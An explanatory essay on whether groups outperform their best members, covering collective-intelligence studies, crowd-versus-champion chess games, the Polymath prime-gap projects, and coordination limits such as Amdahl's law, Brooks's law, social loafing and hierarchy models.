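People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups, in a study described in *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024). Groups worked on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas, negotiation and setting priorities, and those that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores. It predicted performance on an additional complex task with a correlation of 0.52, but correlated only weakly with the average IQ of a group's members (0.15) and with the highest (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members took turns speaking more equally, were better at reading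 emotions from photographs of eyes, or included more women.

The 43 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the largest factor would account for at least 20 percent even if the five tests were uncorrelated. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the largest factor's share is (1 + 4r) ÷ 5, so 43 percent requires an r of only about 0.29. Tests of individuals produce similar figures, though, and *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* gives 30 to 50 percent as the usual range.

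Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding that members' intelligence hardly matters. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that average individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. If they are right, a group's intelligence depends mostly on how intelligent its members are. Rowe and colleagues tested 29 groups of students and found that a two-factor model fitted the scores better than a one-factor model, though 29 groups is a small sample for choosing between them.

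The strongest support for a general factor comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 22 studies of 1,356 groups. How a group worked together predicted its score best, followed by its members' individual skill. Rowe and colleagues object that all 22 studies came from the same circle of researchers, that about half were unpublished, and that the analysis left out other researchers' work, most of which had conflicting results. A separate meta-analysis, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found a correlation of only 0.26 between the factor and performance on other group tasks. That correlation explains about 7 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 27 percent for the 0.52 correlation in the original study.

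Some general differences between groups probably exist, but it is still unclear how far they go beyond the members' own abilities. The factor only compares groups with other groups, so the best group in such a study could still perform worse than its best member.

### Twenty tasks compared

Most of these experiments used one task or a handful, which makes it hard to know why their results differ. In *The Task Space* (2026), Hu and four colleagues had 1,231 people do 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, alone or in groups of three or six. They compared each group with a nominal group, meaning the same number of people working alone. Groups beat a randomly chosen member of the nominal group on 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat its best member on only five. Across all combinations of task, difficulty and group size, they beat the best member 26 percent of the time. Their results ranged from three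 times worse than the best individual to 60 percent better.

Groups did very well at unscrambling words and at building words from a set of letters. They had no advantage at hitting moles in an arcade game or at judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. They beat the average person, but not the best one, at typing and assigning rooms.

Hu and colleagues also had raters describe every task on 24 features, such as whether it had a correct answer and whether people could divide it up. They fitted a model to 15 of the tasks and used it to predict the results of the other five. The best predictor of a group's success was whether people could show that an answer was correct. Groups also did better when the task called for creative thinking or could be divided up, and worse when nobody could be sure whether a solution would work. Sorting tasks into traditional types, such as "generating ideas",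 predicted the results no better than ignoring the task.

The groups beat the best individual at one creative task, finding English words, but not at another, writing an advertisement. Anyone can check whether a string of letters is a word, so each member can find words and add them to the list. A group writing an advertisement spends its time arguing because nobody knows for certain which version will get the most clicks. Hu and colleagues didn't vary these features one at a time, so something else about the tasks might explain part of the pattern. Short online tasks that need no training are also very different from most jobs.

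Still, the other evidence fits the idea that checking matters. In letters-to-numbers problems and arithmetic puzzles, wrong answers are quick to spot. *The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) compared two classes of problem that were about equally hard to solve, one of which had solutions that were easier to verify. People were much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in that class.

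Even when a group can check its answers, its members have to find different things for it to do better than its best member. Splitting the work helps by making them look in different places, as when each member of a word-building group starts from a different letter.

When members can't check an answer on the spot, they need another way to know whom to believe. In *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, Meslec (2014) had 333 students rank 15 survival items for a crew stranded on the Moon, first alone and then in groups of about four. Groups prompted by an analogy to look for their most expert member scored about 3 points better than their best member on average, while groups that chose their own way of deciding scored 1 to 3 points worse. Scores varied a lot between groups, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

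The Good Judgment Project could do this more systematically because every question eventually had an answer. After a year it knew who had forecast well, and it could put those people together and give their opinions more weight. But a good record in one field is weak evidence of good judgment in another, and some questions never produce a record. The moral dilemmas in Hu's experiment had no answer that members could check and no past results to show whose judgment was best, and groups' advantage on them was one of the smallest.

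## What happens when a task cannot be divided?

Thousands of engineers can work on an airliner at the same time, but they can't divide up the work of choosing a move in Go. According to Arbital, a company's expected performance on tasks like this ranges from worse than an ordinary person's to about as good as a very good person's. In 2010, before computers could beat the best human players, even a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world Go champion.

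According to Arbital, company strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. People can pool forecasts about events that will soon happen or not, but nobody has found a comparable way to pool strategies. Averaging them doesn't work. For example, a furniture maker might do well selling cheap tables to many people or expensive tables to a few, but badly selling middling tables at a middling price.

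Arbital offers this as a general observation, without data. Outsiders who think they see a better strategy for a company are often wrong. Some strategic work can also be divided, since one team can study competitors while another estimates costs, but fitting the findings together is harder to share. The right price for a table depends on its design, the design depends on what the factory can make, and the factory's costs depend on how many tables people will buy at that price.

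Bostrom describes such problems more generally in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence*, Pollock's notes on Bostrom's book. A loosely integrated collective may be unable to solve problems with "multiple complex interdependencies that do not permit of independently verifiable solution steps". On Simon's safe, this would mean that turning one dial changes the correct setting of the others, and none of the dials clicks. Bostrom suggests that some art, strategy and scientific breakthroughs may be like this. He also speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because human brains are barely capable of it, and compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

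Bostrom admits that we can't clearly see which problems belong in this category, so his idea is hard to test. A defender can call a problem indivisible whenever a group fails at it and divisible whenever a group solves it. A fair test needs a task whose structure we already understand, such as chess.

### Kasparov against the World

A chess team can divide some of its analysis by having each member study a different line of play. This helps less than one might expect, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead one more move by either side multiplies the work by about 30. If 50,000 people shared the work perfectly, they could look only about three moves further ahead than one person. If they considered just the three most promising moves in each position, they could look about ten moves further ahead, five by each side. That would be a big advantage, but they would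 have to trust each other's analysis and agree on one move.

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, began a chess game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries did. The team, called the World, played black and chose its moves by plurality vote, so the most popular move won even if most people had voted for something else. One move by each side took two days. Kasparov had 12 hours to move, the World's official advisers had the next 12 to write recommendations, and everyone then had 18 to discuss them and vote. Microsoft, which hosted the game, spent the last six hours checking the votes.

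Microsoft had reason to fear an embarrassing defeat, because Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. It recruited four young players as advisers. Étienne Bacrot was 16 and already a grandmaster, the highest title in chess. The others were 19-year-old Florin Felecan, 14-year-old Elisabeth Paehtz, and Irina Krush, the 15-year-old American women's champion.

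Krush soon became the most influential. On move 10 she found a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and persuaded Paehtz to recommend it as well. It won 53 percent of the vote. Krush also kept an analysis tree, a branching record of the moves people had suggested on the game's forum and the objections others had found. The tree saved people from repeating each other's work and gave voters a detailed argument for the move she recommended.

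Much stronger players began sending Krush their ideas, including Russian grandmasters in St. Petersburg. One of them, Alexander Khalifman, found a subtle pawn move on move 18. The other three advisers preferred a knight move, but Krush recommended Khalifman's idea and it won the vote by 43 percent to 35. The World followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

By then only seven pieces remained on the board, including a new queen for each side. Chess programs of the time gave poor advice about such positions. On move 51 the voters rejected Krush's recommendation by 39 percent to 34. On move 58 her advice reached Microsoft late because of an email mix-up, and the voters chose a weaker move. Kasparov won four moves later. Crowther (2025), in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, blames the voting system, because the mass of voters ignored the key players' best advice at a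 crucial moment.

Later analysis points to a different cause. Databases that give the correct result of every chess position with seven pieces now show that the World could still have drawn after move 51 and was already losing before move 58. The losing mistake came on move 54, when the voters did follow Krush and gave up a pawn. The other three advisers had all suggested queen moves that would have held the draw, but the voters didn't recognize that these were right, partly because Krush had guided them so well for forty moves. Ignoring her on move 51 may still have hurt their chances, since Kasparov later said he had considered her move there a dead draw.

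Arbital cites Kasparov's game against the World as evidence that large groups don't play far above their best member. The evidence is weak, because the World lost to a player who was probably stronger than anyone on its team. The team was still level with Kasparov after 50 moves, and he said he had never put so much effort into a game. None of the team's four advisers could have expected to do as well alone.

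But Crowther writes that a small number of young players dominated the analysis, with help from chess programs. The 50,000 voters therefore don't deserve most of the credit. Kasparov also had help from two players he consulted, and he revealed after the game that he had been reading the World's forum.

### A loss, a draw and another loss

In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand played one game against 68,969 people on Chess.com. According to Green's *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*, the crowd had four coaches and again found a good new move in the opening, but Anand won in only 24 moves.

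The following year Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played one game against more than 143,000 people. The Independent reports that Chess.com had predicted a decisive win for him. The game was Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns so that players can't rely on memorized openings. It lasted from 4 April to 20 May 2025, about a day and a half for each pair of moves.

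The World nearly lost on move five, when 35 percent of voters chose a bishop move that would have given away a piece for nothing. That move fell only 700 votes short of winning the vote. In *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, TarjeiJS also describes the World's pawn advance on move 12. Dane Mattson, one of the World's five coaches, recalled that the team felt "demoralized" by it. Carlsen was happy to see the move at first, but then realized that it was good. The position soon became equal, and the World forced a draw by repetition after 32 moves.

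Drawing with Carlsen is an achievement, but a player can draw by avoiding serious mistakes, without having better ideas than the opponent. Carlsen said that the World had played "very, very sound chess" and had perhaps not chosen the most enterprising moves. A crowd with plenty of time should be fairly good at avoiding mistakes, because if one person finds the flaw in a popular move, others can set up the position and check. Mattson said the team became more organized as the game went on, looking for moves that might lose the game and preparing for Carlsen's likely replies.

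The long thinking time probably helped the World more than it helped Carlsen, who can see in minutes what weaker players might need a day to find. The coaches, who included a grandmaster, also helped. Some voters may have used chess programs, which now play much better than any human. The vote on move five suggests that most didn't, since any program would have spotted the lost piece immediately. But a few people with programs could have influenced everyone else through the forum, and nobody could watch 143,000 people at home. We therefore can't tell from the draw how well the crowd would have played on its own.

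Chess.com held an even larger game that autumn, against a weaker opponent. The opponent was Levy Rozman, who makes chess videos as GothamChess and is an International Master, one title below grandmaster. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that Rozman won in 41 moves.

| Opponent | Year | Size of the World team | Result for the World |
|---|---|---|---|
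| Garry Kasparov | 1999 | More than 50,000 | Lost in 62 moves |
| Viswanathan Anand | 2024 | 68,969 | Lost in 24 moves |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2025 | More than 143,000 | Drew in 32 moves |
| Levy Rozman | 2025 | 225,054 | Lost in 41 moves |

The World's coaches couldn't control the vote against Rozman. On move 16 they recommended a quiet queen move, but the voters nearly pushed a pawn instead, which would have been a mistake. The voters pushed it on move 17. The coaches then rallied people behind an imaginative pawn move that won by 17 votes and revived the World's chances. Three moves later the World fell into a trap that cost it the game. Mattson said the team's discussion had failed to influence the voters' enthusiasm.

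This loss supports Arbital's claim better than the loss to Kasparov does. A team of 225,000 may well have included someone as strong as Rozman, and it would probably have done better by letting that person choose every move. The voters also kept changing. In both 2025 games, only about one in nine participants voted on an average move, so those who chose a plan might not have been there to carry it out.

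Mistakes are also hard to undo in chess, and one brilliant move from the crowd doesn't make up for a later blunder. Suppose that one serious mistake loses the game. Over 40 moves, a player who avoids such mistakes on 99 percent of moves gets through safely about 67 percent of the time, while a crowd that avoids them on 98 percent of moves does so about 45 percent of the time.

### Mathematics in public

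A bad idea for a proof wastes some time, but once somebody finds the error, mathematicians can go back to where they were. Readers can also check a proof one step at a time. However, a hard theorem may depend on a single idea that makes all the steps fit together, and a hundred people can't find that idea by each working out a part of it.

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers wanted to know whether a large number of people could do research together, so he proposed on his blog that mathematicians solve a problem in public, through many small contributions. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) describes what happened next. Polymath is the participants' collective name. Their first project concerned a theorem about something like noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. According to the theorem, if the board has enough dimensions, any set that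 fills a fixed share of the squares must contain a complete line. The theorem already had a difficult proof that used methods from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. Dozens of mathematicians contributed. They had a convincing outline after six weeks, but writing it up took nearly six months.

Later projects had mixed results. Groups working on Olympiad problems, which are hard but have known solutions, always solved them within 48 hours. A project that looked for a fast way to find large prime numbers produced only a modest partial result. Several others began with as much enthusiasm as the first project but stalled because the promising ideas ran into obstacles and too few people kept working. Since everything was public, other researchers could still use what these projects had found.

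The eighth project was about gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by only 2, as 11 and 13 do, but they haven't proved it. Until 2013 they hadn't even proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some fixed number, however large. That year Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of neighboring primes are at most 70 million apart.

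Zhang's proof uses a pattern of numbers such as 0, 2 and 6. Adding these to 5 gives 5, 7 and 11, which are all prime. The pattern 0, 2, 4 doesn't work, because one of the three sums is always divisible by 3. Zhang showed that a suitable pattern with enough numbers gives at least two primes when added to each of infinitely many starting points. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the pattern. He needed a pattern of 3.5 million numbers, and the one he chose was less than 70 million wide. Anyone could improve the result by proving it with fewer numbers or by packing them more tightly.

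People began doing so within weeks. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, meant to spend a few minutes on the problem and was drawn in by the chance to hold a world record briefly. He and others soon turned the discussion into a Polymath project, which split into five groups. Three worked on estimates of how evenly the primes are spread. The fourth used those estimates to reduce how many numbers the pattern needed, and the fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. Tao compared the arrangement to a "factory production line". One group's improvements fed into the next group's work, and for several weeks the bound fell almost daily.

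This worked because the groups needed to tell each other very little. The group searching for narrow patterns only had to know how many numbers a pattern should contain, much as the builders of the Saturn rocket and the Apollo spacecraft only had to agree on a hundred wires. People later wrote a few lines of code to handle some of the connections automatically.

A fairly small group did the hardest work. The forum received about fifty comments a day at its peak, but Tao recalls that only "a couple of us" finished the group's reading of Zhang's paper. Several large gains came from specialists who weren't originally involved, because a public project made it easier for people with the right knowledge to notice that others needed it. János Pintz, who had helped develop the method Zhang used, found a way to shrink an error, and the number the pattern needed fell almost immediately from about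 6,000 to about 5,000. Another outsider shared a collection of narrow patterns he had computed more than ten years earlier. When the participants worked out the best form for one part of the argument, somebody pointed out that an earlier paper already contained it.

### Do individuals find the methods and crowds improve the numbers?

After three months, Polymath had reduced the bound to 4,680. While its members were writing up the result, James Maynard found a simpler argument that reduced it to 600. Maynard then joined a second phase of the project, which reached 246 after another eight months.

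| Proven gap | Who | How |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang, 2013 | First proof that any fixed gap is enough |
| 4,680 | Polymath, 2013 | Improved each part of Zhang's argument |
| 600 | Maynard, 2013 | New and simpler method |
| 246 | Polymath, 2014 | Improved Maynard's method |

The size of each reduction in the gap is a poor guide to its difficulty, so it is weak evidence against the idea that individuals supply new methods and crowds refine them. Polymath first cut the gap by a factor of about 15,000, and Maynard by a factor of less than 8. In *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), Su Weijie, an OpenAI researcher who used AI to lower the bound to 186 in 2026, said that Zhang's result mattered far more than the figure of 70 million because it changed what mathematicians thought they could prove.

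This conclusion still calls for caution. The eighth Polymath project mostly did what it set out to do, which was to understand Zhang's argument and improve his number. The first project set out to find a new kind of proof, and it found one. Zhang himself modified and combined methods that at least seven other mathematicians had developed. Many people had worked alone on prime gaps without finding anything comparable, so it would be unfair to compare a handful of public projects with only the most successful individuals.

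Tao is also hard to classify. The survey *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014) reports that he and Maynard made the same advance simultaneously, while Tao was leading the Polymath project. Perhaps months of going through the old argument with other people helped him see the new one, but he might equally have found it without them. The survey also reports that, besides improving the bound, the project's first phase removed the need for some very deep results from another branch of mathematics, if one accepted a bound of 14,950.

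The bound of 246 stood for twelve years, until Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*. That is the smallest possible improvement, because it uses a pattern of 49 numbers instead of 50. Maynard's method had made Polymath's early estimates about the spread of primes unnecessary for this problem, and Polymath had reached 246 without them. Stadlmann, working alone, combined Maynard's method with relaxed versions of those estimates and of her own. She thinks the approach could go further with more computing power, since some of her calculations already took days.

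## Why does adding people stop helping?

Polymath's five groups shared out their work unusually well, but most jobs include some steps that people can't share. Suppose a survey of a city's housing takes one person ten days, starting with a day of planning that only one person can do. Ten people can split the other nine days and finish in 1.9 days total. A hundred people need 1.09 days, and no number of people can finish in less than one day, because the planning takes that long.

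### Steps that have to wait

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against building computers out of many processors working side by side. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers ran were housekeeping, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. Engineers might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it to a third of its size, so housekeeping alone would hold a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor. Amdahl's paper contained no equations, but the argument fits in one line:

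speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Here s is the serial share of the work and N is the number of workers. When a tenth of the work is serial, 10 workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 are 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers is 10 times as fast.

If the whole task is serial, s is 1 and the speedup is 1 for any N. An organization therefore can't complete a single line of reasoning faster than its members can. If someone needs an hour to follow an argument to its conclusion, a colleague can't do the second half hour at the same time, because it starts from wherever the first half ends. Handing over in the middle takes longer, since the colleague first has to learn what the other person has worked out. An organization can still get the answer sooner by employing someone who thinks faster or already knows it.

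Amdahl's law mostly limits how soon an organization can finish a given job, and has much less effect on how large a job it can take on. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported on three programs at Sandia National Laboratories that were between 0.4 and 0.8 percent serial. On a machine with 1,024 processors, the formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but Sandia measured speedups of more than 1,000. Its researchers had used the extra processors to run larger and more detailed simulations, and the serial part hadn't grown with them. In the same way, a hundred surveyors could spend one day on a common plan and then nine days each on a different city. In ten days they would do what would take one person 901 days, which is about 90 times one person's rate.

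### Everyone talking to everyone

Amdahl's formula treats coordination as free. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that it can cost more than the extra people contribute. If everyone on a team of n people has to talk to everyone else, there are

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs to keep in touch. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so the team grows tenfold and the conversations more than a hundredfold.

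Suppose each person spends 1 percent of the working week, about 24 minutes, talking to each colleague. Ten people then do the work of 9.1 people working alone, and fifty do the work of about 25, which is close to the maximum. A hundred people would spend 99 percent of their time talking and do the work of one.

A firm of a hundred people doesn't need every pair to talk, because one announcement can replace many conversations. Alex Komoroske, who spent 13 years at Google, agrees in Clearer Thinking's *Do organizations have to get slower as they grow?* (2022) that the number of pairs is only an upper bound. But he thinks large organizations come closer to that bound than people assume, because employees won't say some important things in front of a crowd. They may doubt that another team can do its job, or know that something the boss considers easy will be very hard. He thinks this slows organizations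 down even when everyone in them is able, hardworking and cooperative.

Brooks's best-known remark is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Four programmers with six person-months of work left would finish in a month and a half. Suppose their manager adds four more, and each newcomer spends a month learning the system from one of the original four. Nobody writes any code that month. The eight then need another three weeks, so the project finishes about a week later than it would have with four. With twelve person-months of work left, adding the same four people would have saved two weeks. Extra staff are therefore most likely to delay a project near its end, when managers are also most likely to notice that it is late.

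### Pulling on a rope

People in groups may also try less hard. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, found that each person pulled less hard as the group grew, which is now called the Ringelmann effect. In his best-known figures, eight people pull only about four times as hard as one. His measurements couldn't show whether people were slacking or pulling at slightly different moments.

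Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated poor coordination from reduced effort in an experiment published in 1979. They asked students wearing blindfolds and headphones to shout as loudly as they could. Each student sometimes shouted in a real group and sometimes shouted alone while believing that others were shouting too. A student who was really alone had no one to coordinate with, so any drop in volume had to come from reduced effort.

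| | Real group | Alone, but believing in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 66% of their solo volume | 82% |
| Six people | 36% | 74% |

Reduced effort accounts for about half of the loss in pairs and about 40 percent in groups of six. These proportions probably don't carry over to offices, because part of the coordination loss came from shouting voices failing to combine perfectly. Reduced effort is easier to fix than poor coordination. In later experiments by the same psychologists, people stopped holding back once they believed someone could measure each person's shouting separately.

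### What programmers' records show

Open-source software, which anyone may read and modify, has a public record of who changed what. Researchers have used these records to study how output per person changes as teams grow, though the records don't show whether a drop comes from reduced effort or poor coordination.

Two research groups at ETH Zurich disagreed about whether output per person falls as software teams grow. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found that it fell in all 58 projects they studied. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) links the size of the drop to how densely programmers came to edit each other's code as their teams grew. Didier Sornette and colleagues found that output per person rose in most of their 164 projects. Both groups suspected that their results differed because of the projects they chose. Most of Sornette's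 projects had fewer than 50 contributors, and Scholtes had deliberately chosen larger ones.

*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this by applying each method to the other study's projects. Sornette's method found rising output per head in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and Scholtes's method found falling output per head in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects that could be traced. The methods therefore mattered more than the projects, and both methods had flaws. Sornette's discarded statistically weak results, which tended to remove the cases where team size made little difference. Scholtes's included the first days of each project, when founders often upload code they wrote earlier, so a tiny team seems to produce a huge amount. Correcting both methods and using all the projects halved the disagreement but didn't end it.

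Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how each side defined the team. Sornette counted people who had contributed within the same five days, and Scholtes counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), from Sornette's side of the debate, reports that a core group can write up to 90 percent of a project's code. A long window counts many people who fixed one small thing and left, which lowers average output per person. A short window can make larger teams look more productive, because more people contribute in a busy week and each of them probably does more.

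The best evidence so far favors Brooks. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022) sampled 201 projects so that small and large teams were both well represented, and left out unusually large uploads. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling team size was associated with a 22 to 30 percent drop in output per person. Total output would still rise by 40 to 56 percent. At that rate, growing from 10 people to 80 would multiply output by about three or four, so extra people do help, but each adds less than the one before.

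Team size alone explained less than 15 percent of the differences in output per head, so a manager would learn little about a particular team from its headcount. Output here means the amount of code changed, not its value. The program used to extract the records can also affect a study's conclusion. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated three studies of software projects with four such programs, and in one of the three the choice of program changed the conclusion.

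In some settings, output per person doesn't fall as teams grow. Gut and Goldman describe a study of commercial projects by Lavazza and colleagues that measured output by the functions the software provides instead of by its code. In most cases, the study found no clear effect of scale. Larger projects were more productive in Java and Visual Basic, and less productive only in PL/I, an older language. Murić and colleagues found that output rose faster than headcount in open-source teams of fewer than 20, though the advantage began to shrink above ten people. In the most productive small teams, a few programmers did most of the work and others contributed occasionally. Brooks had recommended a similar arrangement, a "surgical team" in which many assistants support a few specialists.

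### How fast a hierarchy can read

Larger organizations cut down on conversations by having people report to managers. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) asked how quickly managers can combine many reports when each manager can handle only one at a time.

Suppose they want the best of N project proposals. Each of P managers takes an equal pile and keeps the best one in it. The managers then pair up, and one of each pair compares their two winners. This halves the number of proposals each time until one is left. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the time this takes as

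steps = N ÷ P + log₂ P

| Managers | Steps to find the best of 1,024 proposals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 37 |
| 128 | 15 |
| 512 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 11 |

The first 32 managers save nearly all the time, and the last 512 save none. With a million proposals, the minimum time rises only to about 21 steps, but reaching it takes half a million managers. The shape of the hierarchy also matters, since one chief with 32 subordinates needs 64 steps because the chief has to read 32 winners one after another. When Schulte and Grüner also let managers make mistakes, Radner's arrangement still chose better than the two more regular hierarchies they compared it with.

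A few extra steps can matter when conditions change quickly. An ice cream shop can use yesterday's sales to decide how much to make today. A company that sets production for a thousand shops has to process a thousand reports, and by then the weather may have changed. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) uses this kind of delay to answer the old question of why large firms can't at least match small ones by copying them. A large firm could let each shop decide for itself, but if it did so for every decision, it would become a thousand small firms.

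Delay doesn't always outweigh the advantages of size. The large company can use sales in one town to predict demand in the next, and independent ups and downs in different towns partly cancel out. Van Zandt and Radner show that under some assumptions these advantages are large enough for costs to keep falling as the company grows.

### Orders that wear away

Information also changes on its way through a hierarchy. In an experiment by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, eighteen people in turn copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and ended up with a recognizable cat. The economist Oliver Williamson built a theory of firm size on this in 1967, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate. If subordinates carry out a fraction a of what their superior intends, then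 in a firm with n levels the share of the top manager's intentions that reaches the bottom is

control = aⁿ⁻¹

If each level of a firm carries out 90 percent of what the level above it wants, the lowest of five levels carries out about 66 percent of what the top wants. Adding a level brings in more workers, but each does less of what the firm wants, and eventually the extra output doesn't cover the extra wages.

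The most profitable firm size is extremely sensitive to a, the share of control kept at each level. Suppose each manager supervises ten people and earns 50 percent more than they do, and a perfectly directed worker would produce output worth twice a worker's wage. If each level keeps 90 percent of control, profit is highest with five levels and 10,000 production workers. At 95 percent, it is highest with eleven levels and ten billion production workers, more than the world's population. The theory therefore explains the size of real firms only if they lose substantial control at each level, or if something else, such as the number of customers, limits their growth first.

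How much control firms lose between levels of hierarchy depends on what they are trying to control. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used questionnaires from 2,363 people in 215 departments. It found that control over results passed through three levels with fairly little loss, but control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. A head office can probably get every branch to pursue its sales target, but probably can't get every branch to treat customers the way it wants.

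Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. In eight of ten simulations, control collapsed within a hundred rounds of decisions. But control hadn't collapsed in an earlier version of their model. They found that result unrealistic, so they added the assumption that distortion gets worse as information gets worse, which caused the collapse. They had some evidence for this assumption from memory experiments, but the simulation is weak support for their claim of "inevitability".

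Luis Garicano's model of hierarchy, published in 2000, is more favorable to adding people. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to a specialist, who passes on whatever is still too hard. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and each question takes 12 minutes of the specialist's time. If workers can solve nine problems in ten, one specialist can support 50 of them, or 25 if they can solve only eight in ten. Halving the time a question takes doubles both numbers. Firms can therefore grow by training workers or by making it easier to ask for help. In this model, though, the hardest problem a firm can solve is the hardest one its best specialist can solve, so adding workers doesn't let it solve harder problems.

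### Why isn't everyone in one firm?

The British economist Ronald Coase asked this in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He argued that firms exist because buying everything on the market is costly. Someone has to find prices and negotiate a contract for each transaction, whereas an employee agrees once to follow instructions within certain limits. But organizing work inside the firm gets more expensive as the firm grows, and its managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. A firm should expand until arranging one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm.

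The models of delay and lost control explain why those internal costs rise. The rising costs don't limit how many people can cooperate, because a firm can stop growing and still buy from others. Apollo relied on about 20,000 contractors, and no manager had to run them all as one company.

Better communication could make firms larger or smaller. Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger by making distant branches easier to run, but added in a footnote that it would make them smaller if it cut the cost of using the market more than the cost of running the firm. Van Zandt and Radner cite a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms.

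Firms have kept growing past apparent limits. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of a 2002 thesis, Canbäck observed that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart and Amazon have since each employed well over a million people.

The evidence on output per head is mixed. Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West analyzed more than 23,000 public companies and found that profit per employee shrank as the number of employees grew. In manufacturing, however, national statistics in most rich countries show that large firms produce more per worker than small ones. This shows that the other advantages of size often outweigh the burden of coordination. It doesn't show that hiring makes a firm more productive, because large factories can afford better machines and productive firms are more likely to become large.

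### Needing fewer conversations

The most direct remedy is modular design, which divides a product into parts that people can work on without knowing much about the others. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 450 pairs within teams and 45 between leaders, for a total of 495 instead of the original 4,950. Apollo's engineers limited connections in hardware the same way, running only about a hundred wires between the rocket and the spacecraft.

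Gote and colleagues' data fit this idea. Programmers produced less in teams where a larger share of edits were to other people's code, presumably because they had to understand that code first. This doesn't prove that dividing up the code would have made the same teams faster, since a badly organized program may also be hard to improve for some other reason.

Standards reduce the need for coordination across an industry, as modules do within a project. If each of 20 light bulb makers had to agree on a fitting with each of 50 lamp makers, they would need 1,000 agreements. With a standard socket, each of the 70 firms only has to follow one document. Similarly, the staff of a new fast-food restaurant can follow the chain's manual instead of working out how to run a kitchen.

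Shared software makes other conversations unnecessary. Version-control programs such as Git let programmers work on separate copies of the same code and flag where their changes conflict. Automatic tests can show a newcomer that a change has broken something, without anyone else checking. Such tools may be part of why open-source projects can have more than a thousand contributors.

These remedies work best when people know in advance where to put the boundaries. If a phone maker decides halfway through a project that the phone must be much thinner, the battery, screen and case teams have to start talking to each other again.

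## Do discoveries come from large teams or from exceptional individuals?

Scientists can't divide up their work in advance as well as a phone maker can, because they don't yet know what they will find. But they have been moving into teams for decades. In the Web of Science, a database of research papers, the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Over the same period, the share of papers written by teams rose from 17.5 percent to 51.5 percent in the social sciences, and from 19 percent to 57 percent even in mathematics, which requires little equipment.

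Other researchers cite team papers more often than solo papers. In science and engineering, the average team paper received 1.7 times as many citations as the average solo paper in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. In the 1950s, a solo paper was more likely than a team paper to become one of the most cited, but by the end of the century, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo one to reach 1,000 citations.

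These figures compare citations per paper. If four people each work as hard as a solo author and their joint paper gets 2.1 times the citations, they get about half as many citations per person as the solo author. But co-authors often work on several papers at once, so we can't infer the hours spent on a paper from the number of names on it. Teams may also get more citations because well-funded laboratories employ more people and better ones.

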